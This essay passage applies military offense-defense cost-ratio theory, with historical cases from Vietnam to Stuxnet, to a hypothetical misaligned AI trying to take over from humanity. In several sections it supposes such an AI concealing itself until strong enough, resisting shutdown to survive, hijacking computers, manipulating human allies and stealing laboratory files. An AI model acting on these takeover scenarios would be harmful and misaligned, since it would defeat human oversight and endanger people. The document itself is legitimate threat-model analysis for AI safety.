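An attacker might also win without vast resources. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, compares a superintelligence to the Normans, in that better planning, coordination and tools would let it turn a small base of resources into lasting control over a much larger society. If the analogy is right, it undermines the argument that the ratio is irrelevant, because an attacker with few resources can win only if attacking takes extremely little, and even a moderate increase in the resources needed would stop it.

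### How often the weaker side wins

Wars between very unequal opponents are a rough check on the claim that an attacker with far more resources always wins. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. It then halved the stronger side's score, because strong states usually have other commitments, and counted a war as asymmetric if the halved score was still at least five times the weaker side's. It counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side.

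In a later book with the same title, Arreguín-Toft reports 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003. The weaker side won 28.5 percent of them, and its share rose over time:

| Period | Number of wars | Share won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that greater resources guarantee victory. But the scores exaggerate how unequal the opponents were, because they multiply population by number of soldiers, and the two tend to rise together. In 1965 the United States had about ten times as many of each as North Vietnam. That gives a ratio of about 100, or roughly 50 after halving, though 10 would describe the American lead more naturally. A war could enter the dataset if the stronger side had only 3.2 times as many people and soldiers. Many of these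 opponents may have been close enough in strength for an ordinary cost ratio of 3 or so to decide the result, so their wars are weak evidence about an attacker with 100 times the defender's resources.

The dataset also leaves out conflicts that never became wars. A weak state that sees no hope of winning may give in to a strong one's demands without fighting, and counting such cases would raise the strong side's success rate.

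Arreguín-Toft explains the weaker side's victories mainly by strategy. A direct strategy targets the opponent's armed forces, while an indirect one targets the opponent's will to fight. The weaker side usually does the latter through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side does it by attacking civilians. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76 percent of the time. When one side used a direct strategy and the other an indirect one, the weaker side won 63 percent of the time, and the average war lasted 4.9 years instead of 2.7. Arreguín-Toft thinks strong states lose because of the delay. Their leaders and citizens expect a quick victory over a much weaker enemy, and many eventually give up when it doesn't come.

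The theory explains the trend less well. Mismatched strategies rose from 5.9 percent of the wars in 1800–1849 to 22.2 percent after 1950. That increase seems too small to account for the rise in the weaker side's share of victories from about an eighth to half.

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, had already attributed such defeats to unequal stakes. In the wars Mack examined, such as those in Algeria and Vietnam, the insurgents were fighting a foreign occupier, so the war was total for them. They could not invade the stronger country, so for that country the war was limited and had to compete with its government's and citizens' other priorities. The insurgents only had to avoid losing until casualties, taxes and conscription created enough opposition in the stronger country that its government withdrew an army undefeated in the field.

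For more than sixty years, France held Indochina with a locally based army of only 15,000. After the Vietnamese took up guerrilla war in 1946, nearly 200,000 French troops were not enough. The defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3 percent of France's forces in Indochina, and France could have raised more troops, but the government no longer had the political support to send them. Holding Indochina had come to require more than thirteen times as many troops, and the increase mattered even though France was far richer than its opponent.

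Mack also points out that none of the strong countries in these wars mobilized more than a fraction of its potential forces. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam were less than a quarter of one percent of the American population, which corresponds to a very small *a* in the formula. The United States had ten times North Vietnam's population, but its force of about 500,000 in Vietnam was only twice the size of North Vietnam's armed forces in 1965. The comparison is crude, since it mixes years and leaves out the South Vietnamese who fought on each side, but it shows that a country's lead in deployed troops can be much smaller than its lead in population.

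Arreguín-Toft objects that a state's relative power doesn't determine its stake in a war as closely as Mack supposed. Britain was far stronger than the two Boer republics it fought from 1899 to 1902, but British leaders believed that the security of India, and with it the empire, depended on controlling the sea route around southern Africa. In Vietnam, American leaders limited the war partly because they feared that a larger one would bring in China and lead to a third world war. Mack and Arreguín-Toft disagree about why strong states hold back, but on either account the United States kept most of its resources out of Vietnam. Its defeat is therefore weak evidence against the claim that an attacker wins when it commits the resources victory requires.

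### An attacker that holds nothing back

An AI might have much less reason to hold back. It would face no elections, and it might regard the loss of a million machines only as an expense. If it expected people to shut it down, its survival would also be at stake. All of this would raise *a*, the share of its resources it was willing to commit.

Mack's human example of this difference is European settlers in a colony, who, unlike the government in Europe, stood to lose their whole position if the insurgents won. Mack expected settlers who broke away and fought alone to be in many ways more formidable than the far more powerful country they came from, because almost nothing would restrain them. If the insurgents commit half of their resources, a colonial power with 50 times as much that commits 1 percent only matches them. Settlers with only twice the insurgents' resources who commit 75 percent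 bring three times as much to the war as the insurgents do. Such commitment does not guarantee success, since the white government of Rhodesia, one of Mack's examples, gave way to majority rule in 1980.

An AI with far more resources than humanity wouldn't need to commit fully to win. With 10,000 times humanity's resources and a cost ratio of 30, it could win using 0.3 percent of what it had, even if humanity used everything. Limited commitment by the AI would protect humanity only if the AI's lead were much smaller. An AI with powerful rivals might have to keep a large reserve. Arreguín-Toft halves the scores of strong states for the same reason.

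Guerrilla warfare would probably also work less well against such an attacker. According to Arreguín-Toft, guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a population that supports them, and they leave their families and farms within the enemy's reach. The strategy therefore depends on the enemy showing some restraint. From 1830 to 1859, Russia fought to conquer the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus, who ambushed Russian columns in the forests of Chechnya and retreated to mountain fortresses. The terrain made the conquest very expensive, but Russia kept fighting and eventually cut down most of the forest, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the fortresses. An AI that cared nothing for human life could use similar methods from the start.

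Such methods are less useful to an attacker that needs the people it is attacking. In 1957 the French army used torture to defeat the insurgents in Algiers. News of the torture turned people in France against the war and strengthened Algerian resistance, and France gave up Algeria within four years. Arreguín-Toft concludes that brutality can win a military campaign but backfires if the aim is lasting political control. An AI that still depended on people to run power stations and make computer chips would have a similar problem, at least until machines could do that work.

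## Whether the ratio can take account of vastly greater skill

Glaser and Kaufmann built their cost ratio so that differences in skill would not affect it, although greater skill lowers the cost of an attack and so might be expected to lower the ratio. Keeping skill out of the ratio is hard when one side is superhuman.

### Best attack against best defense

Glaser and Kaufmann calculate the ratio under an optimality assumption, meaning that both sides choose the best strategies and forces available to them. They also assume that both sides are highly and about equally skilled. Y is then the cost of the best attack against the best defense that X can buy. Par in golf is similar, because it is the number of strokes an expert should need and so depends on the hole, not the player.

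Suppose a country has spent 100 units on an army that would cost 300 to beat if its commander deployed it well. The commander deploys it badly, and an attacker wins by spending 120. The cost ratio is still 3, and the attacker spent 180 fewer units because of the commander's mistake.

This is why Glaser and Kaufmann discount Germany's victory over France in 1940 as evidence about the balance. The French sent their best mobile divisions north into Belgium and left some of their weakest to hold the river Meuse opposite the Ardennes forest, where the main German attack came. German forces were clearly enough to beat France when it was deployed this way. But France might have stopped the same attack with the same tanks if it had kept a strong reserve behind the Ardennes, so the victory doesn't put an upper limit on what it would have cost to beat a good defense.

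Jonathan Shimshoni, a scholar of military strategy, objected to the idea that states have to accept the offense-defense balance as given. Shimshoni argued that states behave more like entrepreneurs, always looking for new ways to combine weapons, doctrine and plans, and that a clever state can shift the balance in its favor. Glaser and Kaufmann answer that a state that does this better than its rival has an advantage in skill, which their theory counts separately. If the two states are equally inventive, the defender answers each of the attacker's new ideas with one of its own, and the offense-defense balance is whatever advantage remains.

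The answer is reasonable for two modern states, which study each other's wars and copy what works. It is much less useful if one side is permanently and vastly better, because the defender may never find a response to the attacker's ideas. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, yet the best programs beat the best humans almost every time. The result of perfect play doesn't help predict who will win those games.

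"The best strategies open to them" can mean the best that exist or the best each side can find. The difference is probably small for two competent general staffs, but it could be enormous for a superhuman attacker. Suppose the best attack that exists would cost 10 times as much as the best defense that exists, but the best attack an AI can find costs a tenth of what humans have spent on the best defense they can find. The first reading gives a ratio of 10, which excludes skill, as Glaser and Kaufmann wanted, but doesn't apply to any war that will be fought. The ratio for the actual war is 0.1, which includes the AI's skill and humanity's lack of it.

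### A separate ratio for each direction

Glaser and Kaufmann partly solve the problem of unequal opponents with a directional balance, which is the cost ratio for one named side attacking the other. Their example is the American nuclear monopoly. From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the best attack available to the United States included atomic bombs and the Soviet Union's did not, so a single ratio would have been inaccurate for both countries.

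The remedy works for unequal weapons but not for unequal skill, because the ratio in each direction still assumes that both sides make the best use of whatever they have. It would handle an AI that had built a weapon humans lacked, but not one that planned better with the same weapons. An advantage in skill can also become an advantage in weapons. While an AI is still developing a new weapon, its talent for research is a form of skill and stays out of the ratio. Once the weapon exists, it counts among the AI's forces and the ratio falls, even if the AI is no more talented than before.

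The two directional balances can be multiplied to give a compound balance. In Glaser and Kaufmann's example, one side's attack has a ratio of 1/2 and the other's has a ratio of 6, so the compound balance is

1/2 × 6 = 3.

If all forces can be used for both attack and defense and the ratios stay constant, there is a range of force levels at which neither side can conquer the other, and the product is the top of that range divided by the bottom. Suppose side A has 100 units of forces and needs half as many as side B to conquer it, while B needs six times as many as A. A can conquer B if B has at most 200 units, and B can conquer A if B has at least 600. Neither can conquer the other between those levels, and 600 divided by 200 is 3, the product of 0.5 and 6.

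Now suppose B's attack had a ratio of 1 instead of 6, which would make the compound balance 1/2. B could then conquer A with 100 units, and A could still conquer B if B had up to 200. If B had 150, each side could conquer the other, so each would have a strong reason to strike first. When the compound balance is above 1, at most one side can win by attacking at any given time.

That is useful to know about two states that would both prefer peace, but it could be dangerously reassuring about a misaligned AI. Say the AI plans so well that it needs only a hundredth of humanity's forces to win, while humanity needs 1,000 times the AI's forces to eliminate it, because its copies are hidden on computers all over the world. Humans who knew these numbers would want to act before the AI had more than a thousandth of their forces, and the AI would want to stay hidden until it had a hundredth. Yet the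 compound balance is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which looks like a strong advantage for defense.

### Skill as a multiplier

One way to put superior skill into the ratio is to treat it as a multiplier on spending. If an attacker gets as much from one unit as an ordinary attacker gets from *s* units, then

cost ratio for this attacker = cost ratio at ordinary skill / *s*.

This always leaves a ratio, however skilled the attacker is.

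The trouble is that an attack reveals only the combined result. Suppose a defender has spent 100, an AI gets through, and investigators somehow establish that 50 was the least the AI could have spent. Any of these explanations fits:

| Cost ratio at ordinary skill | Attacker's skill multiplier | Cost ratio for this attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.5 |

The last column is enough to judge whether the same AI could afford to attack again. The other columns matter for predicting what anyone else could do. In the top row, any criminal with 50 units could have got through, so the defenses are poor. In the bottom row, an ordinary criminal would need 5,000 units, so the defenses are excellent against everyone except the AI.

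More attacks would help to separate the two. If an ordinary attacker needed 300 against the same defenses, the AI's multiplier would be 6. Chess ratings similarly use thousands of games between many different opponents to estimate the players' relative skill. An AI takeover would provide at most one observation, and people might not be able to analyze it afterward. Exercises in which AIs and human teams attack the same test network could provide some evidence earlier, at least about existing AIs.

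A single multiplier is also too simple for an AI whose skills are uneven. Suppose an attack takes an ordinary attacker 100 units of software work and 200 units of construction, or 300 units in total. An AI that is 1,000 times better at software but no better at construction would need 0.1 + 200, or about 200 units, which is only a third less.

The AI would do better to choose a different plan, such as one that requires 1,000 units of software work and 5 of construction. No ordinary attacker would consider this plan, because it costs 1,005. For the AI it costs 1 + 5 = 6, so the effective multiplier is 50 rather than 1.5. An attacker's advantage depends on which plans are available as well as on how good it is at each kind of work. On computer networks, the defender's competence also matters a great deal, as Rebecca Slayton has argued in her work on organizational skill.

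### Skill as access to new plans

In that example, people knew about the AI's plan but could not afford to carry it out. A superhuman attacker might also find plans that no human has thought of.

Suppose a laboratory has spent 100 units on security. Its staff know of three ways to steal its most valuable files. Bribing an employee would cost an attacker 300 units, breaking into the building 400, and hacking the network 500. The cheapest of these attacks costs 300, so the staff believe the ratio is 3. An AI then steals the files at a cost of 2 units.

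The AI may have bribed an employee 150 times as efficiently as a human could (300/150 = 2), or it may have used a fourth method that the staff had never imagined. The cost is the same either way, and the ratio for this attacker is 0.02.

Suppose the laboratory responds by spending another 100, which doubles the cost of all three known methods. If the AI was only using those methods more efficiently, its cheapest attack now costs 600/150 = 4 and the ratio is still 0.02, so the new spending was as useful as the old. If the AI used a fourth method, the attack still costs 2, the ratio falls to 0.01, and the laboratory has gained no protection from this attacker. An analyst who recorded the AI's skill as a multiplier of 150 would have recommended the extra spending in both cases.

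A new method also changes what the staff are comparing. They calculated the ratio of 3 by comparing the cost of an attack with the cost of defenses designed to stop it. With the fourth method, they are comparing the cost of an attack with 100 units of spending on something else. Nobody had spent anything on stopping the fourth method, because nobody can deliberately guard an attack route they cannot see.

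Once investigators work out how an attack was done, the method may become common knowledge. Finding a flaw in widely used software can take rare talent, but people with very little talent can use a published program that exploits it. The lower ratio then applies to ordinary attackers too, until the defenders repair the flaw.

### Whether anyone can tell cheap attack from skilled attackers

Critics of offense-defense theory raised the problem of separating these things long before anyone applied the theory to AI. *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1998) is an exchange of letters about it in the Winter 1998/99 issue of *International Security*. James Davis, Bernard Finel and Stacie Goddard separately challenged articles by Van Evera and by Glaser and Kaufmann that had appeared there in spring 1998, and Van Evera, Glaser and Kaufmann all replied.

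One objection is that analysts who combine a broad definition with the optimality assumption cannot distinguish offense dominance from power or from doctrine, the methods an army trains its forces to use. If an attacker wins quickly, attack may have been cheap, the attacker may have been much stronger, or the defender may have had a bad doctrine. An analyst who believes that defense had the advantage can always say that the loser failed to use the best defense, and one who believes that offense had the advantage can explain a failed attack in the same way. Without an independent way to identify the best choices, no war could prove either analyst wrong.

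Glaser and Kaufmann argue that their theory already separates power, skill and the offense-defense balance. Each affects whether an attack succeeds, and an analyst can estimate them one at a time. The analyst measures power by counting resources, estimates the balance through a net assessment that assumes both sides fight well, and attributes any remaining difference in performance to skill.

This seems logically right. A quantity can be well defined even if nobody can infer it from a single outcome, just as a car has a definite top speed even if we have only seen it in traffic. In practice, though, their method requires an analyst who knows what fighting well would look like. Nobody knows that for a superhuman attacker, so the critics' objection is much stronger in that case.

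Stephen Biddle, an American military analyst, doubts that technology deserves the central place most offense-defense theory gives it. In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Biddle (2001) presents a theory in which the balance depends mainly on strategic and tactical choices, and reports that it outperforms the orthodox theory. Biddle's later book *Military Power* makes a similar argument about land battles. According to a review of *Military Power* (2005), Biddle thinks that how an army uses its forces is as important as the number of troops and the sophistication of their weapons. Biddle traces modern doctrine to methods that armies learned late in the First World War, which let skilled troops survive very heavy fire.

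If this is correct, the optimality assumption holds constant one of the things that matter most. A balance calculated for two armies that fight perfectly might hardly change for decades while the results of real wars varied enormously with how well each side fought. Biddle's alternative lets choices help determine the balance. An AI's better choices would then lower the ratio directly, but this would give up Glaser and Kaufmann's separation between balance and skill.

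Biddle acknowledges that none of these methods can predict much. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) reports his view that predictions based on how armies use their forces have a poor record. It adds that nobody has found empirical support for the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's forces. A ratio of 3 is therefore convenient for examples but not an established fact about war.

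### The Gulf War

In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) describes a disagreement over why the coalition won. "Technocrats" credit command of the air, stealth aircraft and guided missiles, while "humanist" theorists mainly credit better training, skill and dedication. The coalition had all of these advantages, so its victory alone cannot show which mattered most.

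Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, starts from the fact that the coalition lost only 240 of its 795,000 troops in the 1991 Gulf War, or fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of the Israeli loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, itself a famously one-sided victory. The best published prewar forecast was too high by a factor of three, most were too high by a factor of more than ten, and some official projections were reportedly too high by a factor of more than 200. These forecasts used the best net assessment methods available, and Glaser and Kaufmann's way of measuring the cost ratio depends on net assessment.

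Biddle argues that neither technology nor skill alone can explain such low losses. The Marines, who mostly had tanks from the 1960s, lost fewer tanks than the Army did, though they should have lost more if better tanks were the reason. In hundreds of mock battles at the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, a highly skilled American force simulating an enemy with Soviet-designed T-72s had almost always beaten American units with modern M1A1 tanks. In Iraq, poorly trained crews with real T-72s lost badly.

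Skill alone does not seem sufficient either. The Israelis in 1967 and the British in the Falklands in 1982 also fought much less capable opponents, and their loss rates were at least ten times as high. Biddle argues that the difference arose because the new weapons made the defender's mistakes far more damaging than in earlier wars.

Part of the evidence comes from a battle on February 26, when three troops of American cavalry ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm, near a map line called 73 Easting. The Iraqis had piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The piles could not stop a tank round, and they stood out on the flat landscape. Iraqi observation posts also failed to warn the main force, so many crews were out of their vehicles when the shooting began. The Iraqis lost 113 armored vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle.

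Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses and the U.S. Army reconstructed the battle in a computer simulation and then fought it again with different assumptions:

| American side | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in the battle | No warning | 5 |
| As in the battle | Poor positions | about 2 |
| As in the battle | Neither | almost 50 |
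| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| Strung-out formation | Poor positions and no warning | more than 25 |

When the Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. The number of Iraqi vehicles destroyed for each American vehicle lost fell from 43 to about 0.6, a factor of roughly 70, though each side's weapons were the same in both cases.

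The table also shows why a fixed multiplier describes skill poorly. Digging better positions multiplies American losses by two and a half (from 2 to 5) if the Iraqis have no warning, but by about twenty-five (from 2 to almost 50) if they do. So the value of skill at digging in depends on what else the defender is doing right. Biddle calls the relationship nonlinear and suggests that modern technology may be magnifying differences in skill, while changing much less about wars between equally skilled armies.

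These numbers measure losses rather than the cost of the forces an attacker needs, but the cost ratio depends on the losses an attacker will accept. If the American commander had been willing to lose at most five vehicles, the same regiment would have been enough against the actual Iraqis but far from enough against Iraqis who made neither mistake.

Critics have raised several objections to this account. Mueller complains in *The Perfect Enemy* that American analysts tend to ignore the enemy when they assess a war, and Biddle quotes his remark that the Americans gave a war and nobody showed up. Many Iraqi conscripts near the border did surrender quickly, but Biddle estimates that at least 600 tanks fought back, more than the entire German army had in Normandy in July 1944. The brigade's division also counterattacked after losing its positions at 73 Easting.

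Daryl Press argued that the coalition's skill and its technology were each sufficient for a lopsided victory, so neither was necessary. He pointed to Burqan, where Marines without the latest equipment beat the Iraqis, and to Wadi al-Batin, where American tanks seemed nearly invulnerable even at close range. Biddle replies in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) that Press explains the one-sided victory, which was nothing new, but not the record low losses. At Burqan the Marines were mostly defending, which usually brings fewer losses than attacking a prepared position. At Wadi al-Batin the Iraqis destroyed four American tanks, even though at least 76 T-72s scored no more than about 11 hits in total.

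Biddle's argument about casualties is stronger than Press's, but Press may still be right that the coalition would have won easily without one of its advantages. If so, the war is even less useful for separating the effects of skill and technology, because the coalition would have won with either one alone. The simulation is also inconclusive. Biddle acknowledges that it lacks the realism of actual events and uses it alongside the historical record.

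In the simulation, good defensive technique removed most of the benefit of much better weapons, but the "error-free" Iraqis fought to the American standard, so their skill matched the attacker's. Humans could not match a superintelligence in this way, which makes the result less encouraging for defense against a superhuman attacker. Any Western officer could have corrected the Iraqis' mistakes, whereas a defense that looked perfect to every human expert might still contain a mistake that the AI could see. In the simulation, one remaining mistake was enough to keep American losses at 5 or fewer.

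### The Spanish conquests

When small groups of Europeans attacked some of the world's great empires in the early sixteenth century, the gap in resources was certainly larger, and the gap in skill might have been too. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue that an AI could take over the world without vast resources or godlike technology.

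Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took its emperor hostage at a supposedly peaceful meeting, and ruled for a time through captives and puppets. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, yet by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from much richer opponents, some of whom had more cannons than he did.

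Kokotajlo thinks that technology explains only part of this. Local warriors knew the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 of them would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it expertly, and gone home. He thinks they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic cunning that the Europeans had acquired through earlier conquests, such as that of the Canary Islands. The thought experiment is a sensible way to separate skill from technology, because it keeps the weapons and changes the people using them, but its result is a guess.

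It is also unclear how small the attacking force was. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, by Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. If we count only the Spaniards, the ratio of attackers to defenders was about 0.003 to 0.013. If we count everyone who fought on Cortés's side, it was between 0.27 and 2.5. These are ratios of soldiers, and the costs are unknown, but the conquest looks extraordinary only if we leave out the allies.

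The most common objection, which readers of the essay raised, is that disease had made these societies easy to conquer. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Tenochtitlán only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, that it struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that the last battle was still a hard fight against a huge army. Disease played no part in Afonso's victories. In the later talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo reports that reading history books on the subject had not changed the overall conclusion.

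The reply about timing is good, but it does not show how Cortés would have done without the epidemic. Afonso's case avoids the problem of disease, but he wanted only ports, so his success is weak evidence about the cost of total conquest. Kokotajlo may also underrate the technological gap in the Americas, where nobody had faced horses or steel armor in battle before. If so, the conquests depended more on weapons and less on cunning.

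The Incas became better at fighting the Spanish. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, although he never retook the capital. Part of the Spanish advantage had therefore come from surprise, and that part shrank as the Incas gained experience. Humans might also learn from an AI's early attacks, if those attacks left them able to respond and the AI did not learn faster.

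Kokotajlo also infers from Cortés's allies that an AI takeover might begin as a war between groups of humans, in which AI advisers help one side win and end up as the real rulers. It would then be hard to say what the attack had cost, because the answer depends on whether the AI's human supporters count as its own resources. If they do, its talent for persuasion has increased its power ratio, and the cost ratio may look ordinary. If they count instead as people it manipulated, the AI has conquered the world with almost no resources of its own.

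## What counts as a cost when the attacker is an AI

Whether to count an AI's human supporters among its resources is part of a more general problem, which is how to measure both sides' costs in the same unit. Money works fairly well for two states that buy tanks and pay soldiers, but less well for an AI that can copy itself for almost nothing, run on other people's computers, and do without things that people would pay a great deal to keep.

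### Three units, three ratios

Garfinkel and Dafoe list three things an analyst could measure: the resources each side spends, the capabilities it fields, and the utility it loses, meaning how much worse off the effort leaves it by its own standards. For a ground invasion, resources could be measured in dollars and capabilities in armored division equivalents, which express a mixed force as a number of standard tank divisions. They think no unit is best for every purpose. Utility is often the most relevant to strategy but hard to measure. Dollars are easier to count but may mean little without further assumptions.

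Between similar states, the three measures usually move together, because twice the money buys roughly twice the divisions and is roughly twice the sacrifice. With an AI attacker they can diverge. Suppose a bank has spent $10 million on security, which bought 50 years of expert work. An AI breaks in to copy a file, spending no more than it has to. The break-in would take human experts 150 years of work, but the AI does it with $1 million of computing. The bank stands to lose $1 billion, while the file is worth $5 million to the AI.

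| Unit | Attacker | Defender | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources (dollars) | $1 million | $10 million | 0.1 |
| Capabilities (years of expert work) | 150 | 50 | 3 |
| Utility (cost as a share of what was at stake) | 20% | 1% | 20 |

The cost of the same break-in looks very low in the first row and very high in the last. The dollar figure is the right one for judging whether this AI, or anyone who rents a similar one, could afford to repeat the attack. The figure in years of work is a better guide to how the bank would fare against human criminals. The utility figure is relevant to whether the AI would think the attack worthwhile.

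The utility row needed an extra step because two minds share no unit of utility. Doubling every number on the AI's scale would describe the same preferences but double the ratio. Dividing each side's cost by its own stake avoids this but, oddly, makes the ratio depend on how much the AI values the file. If the AI valued it at $100 million instead of $5 million, its cost would be 1 percent of its stake and the ratio would fall from 20 to 1, with no change in the bank's security.

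For the question of who can afford an attack, the defender's unit doesn't matter at all. In the formula for an attacker's prospects, the defender's spending appears in both the power ratio and the cost ratio, so it cancels out and leaves

prospects = what the attacker commits / the least it must spend.

An AI that commits $3 million to an attack costing $1 million has three times what it needs, however we measure the bank's security. The attack's cost is therefore useful on its own, but we also need the defender's costs to judge what defenders get for their money.

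### Copies and hijacked computers

An army has to train every soldier, but an AI that has learned a skill can copy it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Copying makes the cost of a single attack ambiguous. If an AI uses $10 million of computing to learn how to break into a type of network, and then $1,000 for each break-in, the first attack costs just over $10 million, but a thousand attacks cost $11,000 each on average. Defenders can also copy a software fix once someone has written it, though every owner still has to install it.

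An AI might also use computers it had not paid for, as human attackers already do. In 2007, after the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded government, bank and newspaper websites with traffic for weeks. *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (Malone, 2012) puts the cost of the attack at $72,000, the price of renting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Renting 10,000 machines cost about $500 a day. Buying that many at even $300 each would have cost $3 million, but the attackers used machines that other people had already bought. Malone estimates that Estonia's defenses cost $30.5 million, so the ratio of attack cost to defense cost is about 0.002 at the rental price and 0.1 at the purchase price.

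The rental price is the right one for asking what the attackers could afford, but the analyst also has to count the computers an AI could hijack as part of its wealth, valued at that same price. Suppose an AI has $100,000, could hijack $10 million worth of computers, and needs $1 million worth for an attack. An analyst who prices the attack at $1 million but counts only the AI's $100,000 will wrongly conclude that it can't afford the attack. Hijacking also takes some effort, so securing millions of ordinary computers helps protect whatever the AI would attack next.

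The ratio also depends on whose defenses it counts. In Malone's model of one cheap attack on one cheaply defended company, the defender spends $1.32 for each dollar the attacker spends. The figure rises to about $132 when Malone includes 5.7 million American companies and about 86,000 attackers. That figure may describe the burden on the economy, but an attacker who wants to get into one company doesn't have to beat the defenses of the others. An AI that could win by breaking into any one of them would need only enough resources to beat the weakest.

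### Two estimates for Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm, discovered in 2010, that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. It searched for the Siemens equipment that controlled the plant's centrifuges and used it to make them fail. The plant's network was not connected to the internet, so the worm reached it on removable drives. The journalist David Sanger reported that the United States and Israel had built the worm together.

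Malone estimates that the attack cost $4.7 million, which covers ten people for four years, their computing, and one $20,000 centrifuge for tests, plus 25 percent for secrecy. To estimate the cost of defense, Malone averages three guesses at Iran's annual nuclear budget, ranging from $224 million to $826 million, and assumes that Iran spent about 7.8 percent of it on security, as the American nuclear weapons agency did. The result is $34.3 million for physical and computer security. The defense therefore spent about seven dollars for each dollar the attacker spent, a cost ratio of 0.14.

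In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) uses the same attack to argue against the common view that cyberspace favors offense. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, Slayton (2017) summarizes the estimates as hundreds of millions of dollars for the attack and tens of millions for the defense. That suggests an attack-to-defense cost ratio of around 10, though figures this rough allow anything from just over 1 to nearly 100.

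The two estimates of the defense's cost are compatible, since $34 million is in the tens of millions. The estimates of the attack's cost differ by a factor of at least 20, mainly because of espionage. In the policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton identifies intelligence as Stuxnet's main expense. The attackers had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges, and people generally don't keep that sort of knowledge on computers. Malone mentions extensive reconnaissance but doesn't price it separately.

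Slayton's figure for the attack is more believable, because ten people on government salaries could hardly have written the code, spied on the plant and run realistic tests. Malone's ratio also compares four years of attack with one year of defense. Four years of defense at the same rate would cost $137 million and lower the ratio to 0.03.

Both estimates use what the attackers spent, which may be more than they needed. Malone counts the attack as a complete success, while Slayton thinks it set Iran's program back by less than three months. The attackers spent enough to break some centrifuges but not enough to end enrichment, so if their aim was to end it, the cost ratio is higher than their spending implies.

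If an AI had written the code for free, the attackers would have saved most of their budget by Malone's estimate, but only a small part of it by Slayton's. A superhuman AI might be able to work out the engineers' methods from physics or persuade an engineer to explain them, but it couldn't simply download them.

Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier because it was an enormous operation against an isolated plant with rather cheap security. Slayton replies that it deserves study because many states want to cause physical damage through computers, as Russia did when it blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. That is a good reason to study Stuxnet, but it doesn't show that other attacks have a similar cost ratio.

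They also disagree about whether better data are possible. Valeriano suggests using war games. Slayton once asked an organizer of the U.S. National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful breach took, and learned that nobody kept count because recording attempts would distract the people making them. Real intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts either, though these are part of the cost. AI makes the ratio easier to measure in this respect, because a company that rents out an AI agent charges for its failed attempts as well as the successful one.

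### Value minus cost

Slayton thinks it is a mistake to assess costs alone. The definition in Slayton's policy brief is

(value of attack − cost of attack) relative to (value of defense − cost of defense).

On this definition, the exact cost of Stuxnet hardly matters. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. At that rate, even a three-month delay would have been worth $2.5 billion to the attackers, probably more than they spent.

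Slayton warns that a determined adversary may pay for an expensive attack on physical infrastructure. A misaligned AI willing to use all its resources wouldn't be deterred by the expense, so a cost ratio of 30 would protect people only if those resources were insufficient for the attack.

But subtracting costs from value doesn't show how hard an attack is. An attack worth 1,000 that costs 900 leaves the attacker 100 better off, and so does an attack worth 110 that costs 10. If defenders double both costs, the attacker loses 800 on the first attack but still gains 90 on the second. The subtraction also requires putting a value on the AI's aims, which have no market price and which the AI may conceal. Slayton's definition is more useful for judging whether an attacker will want to attack, and the cost ratio for judging whether it can.

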